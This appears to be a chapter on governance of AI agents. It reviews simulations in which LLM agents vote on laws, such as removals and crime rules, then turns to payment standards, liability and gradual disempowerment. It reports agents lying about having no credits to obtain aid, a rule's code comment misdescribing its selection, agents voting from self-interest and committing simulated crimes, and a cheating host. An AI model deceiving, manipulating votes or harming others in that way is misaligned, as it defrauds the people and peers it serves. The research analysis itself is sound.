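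Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every setting. A run succeeded if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the agents had voted to remove somebody.

| Setting | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance is uncertain. Its p-value is .035, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 3.5% of the time if laws made no difference, but this rises to .211 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4's went from three to one.

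### Laws that fail at the vote

Under fatal scarcity, the agents could have kept four members fed by removing one. They often proposed removals but rarely passed them. The table covers 2,171 proposals from all three settings.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the member named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
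| Removal that would apply only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-interest explains part of this. Almost all removal laws gave a rule for choosing whom to remove, and the agent that wrote a law learned whom its rule would pick only when the software tried it out. In the fatal setting, without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when the rule picked others and 19% of the time when it picked them.

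A run could count as successful even if most of its members were removed. In the one successful run under fatal scarcity, the agents voted three to two for a law that removed four of the five members, including the one that wrote it. All three votes in favor came from members the law removed. A comment in the program described the selection as a fair lottery, but the code ranked members by how long they had been in the game.

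Rehm also tried three changes to the fatal setting. Letting the agents reason at length before they proposed and voted raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in all eleven successful runs the agents removed members. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised success to 15%. That agent enacted every removal law it considered, but these groups also passed slightly fewer laws overall, so the result does not isolate the effect of getting rid of the vote.

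A shared reserve of 100 units also raised success to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Once the lake has shrunk, the group is short by 7 units a round, so 100 units cover the shortfall for fourteen rounds. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and only groups running on three of the eight models succeeded. Even so, agents agreed much more easily on sharing a reserve than on whom to expel. Rehm filled the reserve before the game began, so the experiment does not show whether agents would save that much themselves.

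### The power of the ballot

Rehm then tested how much the ballot affected the vote. One group had passed a law that cut catches when the lake's stock fell below a threshold and removed any agent that could not get enough to live on. Rehm put edited versions of this law to agents from all eight models. When the threshold was just above the current stock, the law would remove an agent at once. The ballot named that agent, and 8% of votes were in favour. When the threshold was 10 tons, any removal would wait for a future crisis. The ballot listed no effects, and 55% of votes were in favour.

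These rates are for individual votes. If five agents voted independently at these rates, the law would pass about 0.5% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second, though copies of one model would often vote alike.

Some of this gap is reasonable, because a delayed removal may never happen. In the main runs, agents passed 66 delayed removal laws, and only 24 of those were in runs that went on to remove anyone. A follow-up separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the agent:

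| | Ballot gives no name | Ballot names the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% in favour | 9.3% in favour |
| Removal later | 55.0% in favour | 33.0% in favour |

Within each row, the law is identical and only the ballot differs. Naming the agent that a delayed law would remove reduced support mainly when that agent was the voter. Support fell from 54% to 15% when the ballot named the voter, but only from 56% to 51% when it named another agent.

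The voters had noticed the removal. It was in the summary, and two thirds of them brought it up when explaining their votes on the delayed version. Replacing the summary with the full program made voters more cautious about both versions, but support for the delayed version was still 35%, compared with 4% for the immediate one. Publishing the code of every proposal, as blockchain organisations do, would therefore not remove the effect.

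Whoever designs the ballot has power over the result, just as the chair did by choosing the order of votes on the pool's two fees. The ballot in this simulation showed what a law would do at the lake's current stock. An agent could therefore propose a law that expels a rival when the stock falls below a threshold, and set that threshold slightly below the current stock. The ballot would name nobody, but the law would remove the rival as soon as the stock dropped below the threshold. A designer could prevent this by testing each law at several stock levels and naming everyone at risk, but this would also make a removal harder to pass when the group needed one.

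The people who write the agents' instructions have similar power. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, 34% of agents accepted their own removal without extra instructions. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, though it also promised that the group's survival would reward their sacrifice. Telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. When the law would remove another agent, a note about procedure reduced support more than a note about harm. Across all settings, support fell from 50% to 40% when a note said the removed agent would not survive long, and to 22.5% when a note said removal required a documented violation and a prior warning.

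### Five towns with one constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom and time. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days and could choose from more than 120 actions, including theft, assault and arson. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Every few days, they voted on who had earned new credits. The rules banned crime, but nothing enforced the ban.

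A proposal passed if 70% of all the agents supported it, with the proposer counted as a yes, so in a town of ten it needed votes from six of the other nine. How much the 70% threshold matters depends on how often the agents disagree. If each of the other nine votes yes 55% of the time, independently, about 36% of proposals pass, compared with 62% under a simple majority. If each votes yes 98% of the time, nearly everything passes under either rule.

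Akkil and colleagues ran five towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources but different models.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within four days | Extreme | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | Medium | 15 |

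The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. The GPT-5-mini agents had proposals to vote on but never voted. Agents obeyed the written prohibitions in one town but broke the same prohibitions in another, much as the effect of a written ban on collusion depended on the model.

On the first day, the Claude agents passed an "inaction tax", which took credits from agents that did little and gave them to others. Flora, the agent that proposed it, had instructions to push for taxes and to make doing nothing expensive, so the tax is not clear evidence that the agents invented fiscal policy on their own. Akkil and colleagues do not report whether it made any agents work more.

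In the peaceful town, Akkil and colleagues also confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents told others they had no credits and asked for help while the town's records showed unspent credits. This matters for redistribution because a tax based on those records would be harder to cheat than aid based on what agents say they have.

The results come from one representative run per town, although repeated runs gave broadly similar outcomes. All four models were cheaper versions, and several agents had instructions that encouraged trouble. The differences between towns are large enough to matter, but they are a poor basis for ranking the companies' models.

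### Adding enforcement to the town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built their own version of the town because the original software was not public. They used a newer Grok model and made the rules enforceable. Across four studies, they ran the town 79 times, each time with ten agents for two or three simulated days. From the original logs, they concluded that the agents in the first Grok town had probably died from lack of energy, despite the violence.

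One approach was to prevent crime with software that checked every action before it took effect and refused any that were crimes. Across 18 runs, it refused 341 attempts, and no crime took place. Preventing crime did not always save the town. In one early run with no crime, seven of the ten agents died because they ran out of energy.

In another version, the software capped the number of each type of crime. No run exceeded its caps, but in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching. As with the French share tax, limiting one activity can move agents to a close substitute.

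The other approach was deterrence, in which agents reported crimes and the software punished offenders if the report was proven. Enforcement did not reduce crime at first, partly because victims had to walk to the police station and rarely did. The agents committed 191 crimes over five runs without enforcement and about 260 with it. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. A signed record of every action proved 92% of those reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Agents also committed fewer crimes over five runs with the record (118) than with witnesses (154).

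One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of those crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Half the time, a punished agent committed its next crime within about an hour. Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict and suggested physical confrontation, so punishment took away little of what it had been told to pursue.

The penalty was also too small. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the average penalty was about 69 points per crime, less than the 80 gained. A penalty above roughly 240 points would have outweighed the gain, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test one. Their results therefore do not show that fines fail with AI agents in general, and escalating fines did reduce collusion among agents told to maximise profit.

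The last study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's software. No crimes took place when this host was honest. When the researchers made it cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. The same cheating achieved nothing under a shared record that each organisation checked for itself, in which an action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own approved it.

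This last result follows almost directly from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. Two of them also designed the record system they were testing. The rule also gives every organisation a veto over the others' agents, so a dishonest organisation could refuse its rivals' legitimate actions. The study did not include that form of cheating.

The agents' own behaviour was less predictable. Under the cheating host, agents of the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though none succeeded. They could have proposed a vote to expel the cheating organisation's agents, but none did, so giving agents a vote does not ensure they will use it against whoever controls the system.

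### Agents legislate and people judge

*AgentCity*, a proposal from April 2026, would have agents write laws and software carry them out, while human judges could freeze an agent or punish its owner. Each agent would have a registered owner who puts down a deposit, so that someone can be fined.

The proposal also divides the policy parameters between agents and humans. Agents vote on budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular jobs. Humans set the minimum deposit, the formula for updating reputations and the minimum turnout for a vote. A majority of agents therefore cannot vote to weaken the standards by which others judge it. Humans would need to review their settings regularly, because under the default figures the system takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700.

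Each agent has one vote and ranks all the options. Software looks for groups of agents with unusually similar rankings, which could be a sign of a coordinated bloc. I suspect this would raise many false alarms, because copies of one model tend to answer alike even when they aren't coordinating.

*AgentCity* also relies on four non-voting official agents, which register members, organise debates, brief voters on the evidence and turn approved proposals into code. Rehm's results suggest that the agents that organise debates and brief voters could influence many votes, but *AgentCity* assumes all four are trustworthy and leaves corrupt officials for later work.

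The system has not had a full evaluation. The April paper reports only pilot runs with five agents and simulated contracts, and describes the main experiments as still in progress. Later in 2026, Rehm also listed the system as having no completed evaluation.

### From ten agents to thousands

Experiments with five or ten agents can show that a problem exists. If naming an agent changes votes in a group of five, designers of larger systems have good reason to test their own ballots for the same effect. But the size of the effect may differ in larger systems, because voting changes as a group grows.

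In a group of five where the other four vote at random, a voter decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is about 2.5%. An agent whose owner pays for its computing time has much less reason to study a proposal in the larger group, which is the problem Olson described. None of these experiments charged agents for reading laws.

A larger group also needs somebody to filter proposals. If five agents each propose one law a round and vote on every proposal, they cast 25 votes. A thousand agents doing the same would cast a million. *AgentCity* would require five sponsors for each proposal, but a large system would probably need much stricter screening. The screeners would then hold more power than the designer of a ballot that lists every proposal.

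Some effects, such as that of self-interest on votes, should weaken as groups grow. A law that removes one member gives each voter a 20% chance of removal in a group of five, but only 0.1% in a group of a thousand. If the larger group had to lose a fifth of its members, however, self-interest would be as strong as in the group of five.

The number of agents can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. A town of ten Claude agents is closer to one kind of voter copied ten times than to ten independent citizens, and adding a thousand more copies would not make it more diverse. Researchers also can't predict how a mixed population will behave by adding up the results from single-model towns. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but in the mixed town one stole from another agent that had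 burned down its home.

*AgentCity*'s planned experiments cover 50 to 1,000 agents, which would help fill this gap. At most of those sizes, though, they would test only the complete system against no governance. A large difference would show that the system as a whole helps, but not whether the voting, the enforcement or the human judges caused the improvement.

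## Who sets the rules for AI agents that spend money

The agents in these simulations could vote on their own rules. Companies, card networks and governments set most of the policy parameters for agents that spend real money, and the agents' owners set a few.

### How an agent pays

An agent that shops for a person can use that person's bank card. OpenAI launched such a service, ChatGPT Wallet, in the United States in November 2026. The agent helps find the items, and the user reviews them and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). According to OpenAI, the agent never sees the real card details (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

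Cards work poorly for small payments because a shop usually pays a fixed fee of several cents or more on each transaction. Programs that buy data from other programs may need to pay only a fraction of a cent. Coinbase created a standard called x402 for such payments in 2025. When an agent requests a page of market data, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer in a stablecoin, a service called a facilitator confirms it on the blockchain, and the server releases the data. This takes seconds and requires no account, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026).

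Estimates of how much agents use x402 conflict. International Business Times cites a Coinbase figure of more than 160 million agent payments on its Base network in June 2026 alone. EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026) gives 138 million x402 transactions on Base for the year to 1 July. The two figures may count different things, and neither shows how many agents were paying.

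Other standards deal with orders and permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates to show what a user asked for and approved. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a chatbot pass an order to a shop. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI let rivals adopt it too, so that merchants would have less work.

### Who chooses each number

| Number | Who sets it in late 2026 |
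|---|---|
| Spending cap | The user, if the platform or card network offers the setting |
| Which purchases need approval | OpenAI in ChatGPT Wallet (all of them); EU law for many European card payments |
| Fee on each sale | The platform |
| Price of data sold through x402 | The seller |
| Customer's maximum loss from card fraud | Governments, though banks and card networks can offer more protection |

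The platform decides whether users can choose which of an AI agent's purchases need their approval. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI planned to give users that choice and let them set spending caps and restrict merchants, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). But when ChatGPT Wallet launched, OpenAI required approval for every purchase. This is a sensible precaution for a new product, and OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

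A prepaid wallet depends less on the platform's settings. Fortune (2026) describes one, MoonPay's PayBox, which works with Claude and ChatGPT. A user who puts in $100 can lose at most $100, as long as the wallet doesn't refill automatically.

A spending cap limits how much an agent's mistake can cost but doesn't prevent the mistake. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The agent stayed within its budget, and the airline and hotel delivered what it ordered. Wagman wants mandates to include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", and the industry to settle in advance who pays when an agent ignores them.

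### The body that governs x402

In August 2026, International Business Times reported that the x402 Foundation, an industry body with 40 members, governed x402, while the US government had issued no rules of its own. The foundation began work in July under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The x402 Foundation's charter appears in the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. The table combines the charter with the July membership list from the Linux Foundation (2026).

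| Class | Yearly fee | Members | Votes on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier | $200,000 | 17 | 17 |
| General | $25,000 to $75,000 | 18 | 1, shared |
| Associate | None | 5 | 0 |

The premier members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google, Amazon Web Services, Stripe and Coinbase. The list has no consumer organisation or trade union. A consumer group could apply to join as an associate for free, but it would have no vote.

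The 18 general members share one vote, for which they together pay at least $450,000 a year, more than twice what a premier member pays for a vote of its own. The board picks their representative from their nominees, and a general member can nominate only if it has made at least three technical contributions in the previous six months.

PayPal became a premier member in November. If nobody else has joined or left, the board has 19 votes. Ten representatives make a quorum, so six could carry an ordinary decision if only ten attend. Changing the charter takes 13 votes and the Linux Foundation's consent. A company and its subsidiaries share one seat, so a company cannot buy extra votes as a large token holder can. Such a body can also be run without selling seats. Robertson (2026), in *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?*, found that only two of nine open-source foundations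 give seats to sponsors by rule.

The board controls the budget and can set up programmes that test whether products follow the standard, but the charter gives it no say over technical decisions, which belong to a separate committee. The word "governs" therefore overstates the board's power. Technical decisions can determine who loses money. A stablecoin transfer has no built-in equivalent of a card refund, so a buyer who receives useless data has to ask the seller for the money back. Whether to add a refund procedure to the standard is partly a programming decision, but it affects every buyer.

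### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Older federal rules apply to AI agents, even if Washington hasn't written any specifically for them. Federal law limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For a lost or stolen debit card, the limit is $50 or $500, depending on how quickly the customer reports it, and customers can lose more if they ignore their statements. But a debit payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to whoever made it. Congress wrote that rule in 1978, and it is unclear how it applies to software that exceeds its instructions.

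PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that the law does not make the agent itself responsible. In November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm most cheaply.

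Suppose an agent makes a wrong purchase once in 200 times and each error loses $60 on average, which works out to 30 cents per purchase. A user would have to spend $1 worth of time to check each order properly, while the provider could prevent most errors for 5 cents an order. If users bear the losses, checking isn't worth their time, and the provider may not spend the 5 cents. If the provider bears the losses, it saves money by preventing errors, so liability works like a corrective tax.

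Wagman doubts that private standards can settle who bears the loss, because each company involved would prefer that someone else did. Yet one of Wagman's own examples is a private rule that pushed businesses to adopt chip technology, in which card networks made those that had not adopted it bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. The rule may have worked partly because the law already limited what cardholders could lose, so the companies had to divide most of the loss among themselves. When an agent loses money through bad judgement, the companies can still leave the loss with the customer. California is examining whether major banks do this unfairly to customers who let agents use their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

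European law gives shoppers more protection against some mistakes. They can return most goods bought online within 14 days, so they need not lose much money if an agent buys the wrong coffee machine. This right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, the purchases in Wagman's example. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies from December 2026, covers software, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

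EU law also limits how many payments an agent can make without its owner. Banks must normally check a customer's identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. They may skip this for online payments of up to €30, but only until those payments total €100 or, at banks that count payments instead, until there have been five. The rule was written for human shoppers, and at a bank that counts payments, an agent buying news articles by card for 20 cents each might have to interrupt its owner after every fifth one.

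### New rules in Russia and a court case in America

On 26 November 2026, President Vladimir Putin called for limits on what AI agents may do without a human, and for liability insurance to cover their errors. He asked digital platforms, banks and business groups to agree on rules and propose them to the government, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

The next day, Kommersant reported that the economy ministry had put rules for contracts made by agents into a draft national strategy. For example, a user could have an agent find and buy goods on an online marketplace. The government would decide how to identify the program, its operator and the person it acts for, and how to divide responsibility for any damage. It would test the rules in a legal experiment before writing them into law.

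The technology company Yandex is helping to draft the strategy. The newspaper Vedomosti expects Yandex and the bank Sber to gain the most, because both own marketplaces and AI models. So government rules can raise the same worry about capture as the x402 board.

American courts are deciding where agents may shop. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser can place orders on Amazon for its users. A judge blocked the browser, but in August an appeals court lifted the order, reasoning that the person who instructs the agent is the one using Amazon's computers. The case continues. The ruling did not decide who is responsible for what agents buy, but if other courts applied its reasoning to purchases, it could help companies argue that users are responsible.

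### The right to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that serves them badly. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to change it (voice). Both are possible grounds for legitimacy. A third is accountability, which means that an identifiable person or company has to justify a decision and face consequences if it was wrong.

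Defenders of private standards argue mainly that users can leave. Nobody has to use ChatGPT Wallet or x402, so a company that sets a bad number loses business and has a reason to correct it. It can also act much faster than a regulator. OpenAI's earlier shopping service, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% of each sale. A shop with a 10% profit margin would have given up two fifths of its profit. Few merchants joined, partly because of the fee, and OpenAI closed the service in March 2026, as Quartz reports. When ChatGPT Wallet launched, OpenAI took no cut of sales. Because x402 is an open standard, unhappy developers could also start a rival version.

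One reply is that the alternatives belong to many of the same companies. Visa, Mastercard and American Express helped build ChatGPT Wallet and sit on the x402 board with Stripe and Google, which are behind the two other standards. Shops also have to adopt a new standard before it is much use to shoppers. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* describes Project NANDA, a research effort to keep networks of agents open before large companies make that impossible. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that several large American banks block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money. This may prevent theft, but it also limits which agents customers can switch to.

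Hirschman also objected that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, so the organisation loses the people most likely to make it improve. For example, if everyone who reads the liability terms switches to a better wallet, the old provider is left with the customers who don't read them.

Being able to leave worked against the 4% fee because the merchants who would have paid it could see it beforehand and refuse. It does little for the family with the wrong flights, who discover the problem after paying and can't get their money back by switching wallets. A small seller that an agent omits from its shortlist can't leave either, because it was never the agent's customer.

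### A say for shoppers, workers and voters

Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, argue that the people affected by AI agents' terms should have a say in them. In their view, public debate focuses on how much value AI will add and neglects who gets it, which depends on who controls those terms. Many people who lose out under the terms can't see them. For example, an agent asked for a coffee machine returns a short list, and the shopper can't tell whether it left out a better machine because another seller had paid for placement.

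Two of their examples concern hidden prices set by software. In a 2025 test, volunteers ordered the same eggs from the same shop through the delivery service Instacart. Some paid $3.99, while others paid up to $4.79, 20% more. A study of 258 British Uber drivers found that Uber's share of fares rose from around 25% to 29% after Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, while drivers' hourly earnings fell from over £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. Because the study compares results before and after the change, it can't rule out other causes.

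Candelon and colleagues connect this with Hayek's defence of markets. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy observed that people could tolerate market prices partly because nobody had chosen them, so nobody was to blame. But when a company's software sets a price, somebody has chosen how it does so. Candelon and colleagues want a named person or company to answer for the result, because responsibility is otherwise lost in a long chain of decisions that each look reasonable.

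The main difficulty is deciding who votes and on what. Almost everyone buys things, so almost everyone has an interest in payment rules, but few people want to study them. AI agents could vote for their owners, though the token votes showed how that could go wrong. Voters' interests also conflict. Drivers want a larger share of the fare, while passengers want lower fares. Both groups could agree to cut Uber's share, but the service would close if they cut it too far. Shoppers who voted for unlimited refunds could push the cost onto small shops.

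A single consumer seat on the x402 board would carry one vote in 20. A critic could argue that elected governments should regulate these numbers instead, since they already give everyone a vote. Supporters of direct votes can answer that a payment rule rarely decides an election, and that companies lobby governments between elections.

The Uber drivers would gain from a vote, because they bear the cost of a higher commission and those who depend on the work may not be able to leave. The Instacart shoppers first needed to know that other people were paying less. Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks of the volunteers' results, without any vote.

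### Control that no longer matters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could keep the right to leave and the right to vote while both lose their effect. Institutions respond to people partly because of formal powers such as elections and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles, the formal powers could survive, but institutions would have less reason to respect those powers.

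The process would not require a hostile AI or a plan. Companies replace workers because their rivals do. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, so businesses pay less attention to what ordinary households want. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and listen to them more. AI also produces more of the culture through which people form their opinions. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil money, which often respond less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

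Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work. If a tenth of all workers go on strike, it loses 8% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If only 10% of revenue comes from work, the same strike costs it 1%. The government then has much less reason to negotiate, even though the workers have the same right to strike.

Spending caps could lose importance in a similar way, even if nobody removes them and each one still works. Suppose agents spend $100 million a day, half of it under caps that people have set for their household agents. If companies' agents then start trading with one another and the total grows to $10 billion a day, the capped $50 million would be only 0.5% of spending.

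One reply is that people can keep their influence without working. Retired people in democracies often have a lot of influence, and Norway remained democratic after it became rich from oil. People could also own shares in AI companies and live on the profits. And a gradual change leaves people time to notice it and pass laws.

However, pensioners vote in countries that still need workers. Norway also still needs its citizens to work, and it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Shares are worth something only while courts and governments protect their owners, and those institutions would depend less on people. Time to respond helps only if companies and countries are willing to act while their competitors carry on. Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning and historical comparison, because no country has yet had an economy that could do without most human work.

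Agents' purchases are still a tiny part of the economy, and in ChatGPT Wallet a person approves each one. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only speeds up checkout. Even if it stays, someone who taps "approve" 50 times a day without reading has little real control.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the people harmed by a badly chosen number might be able to change it and find that nothing else changes, so it also matters whether changing the number has any effect. A regulator could test this by lowering the caps in one region for a month and measuring whether agents there buy less, or whether the same purchases go through company accounts that no household controls.
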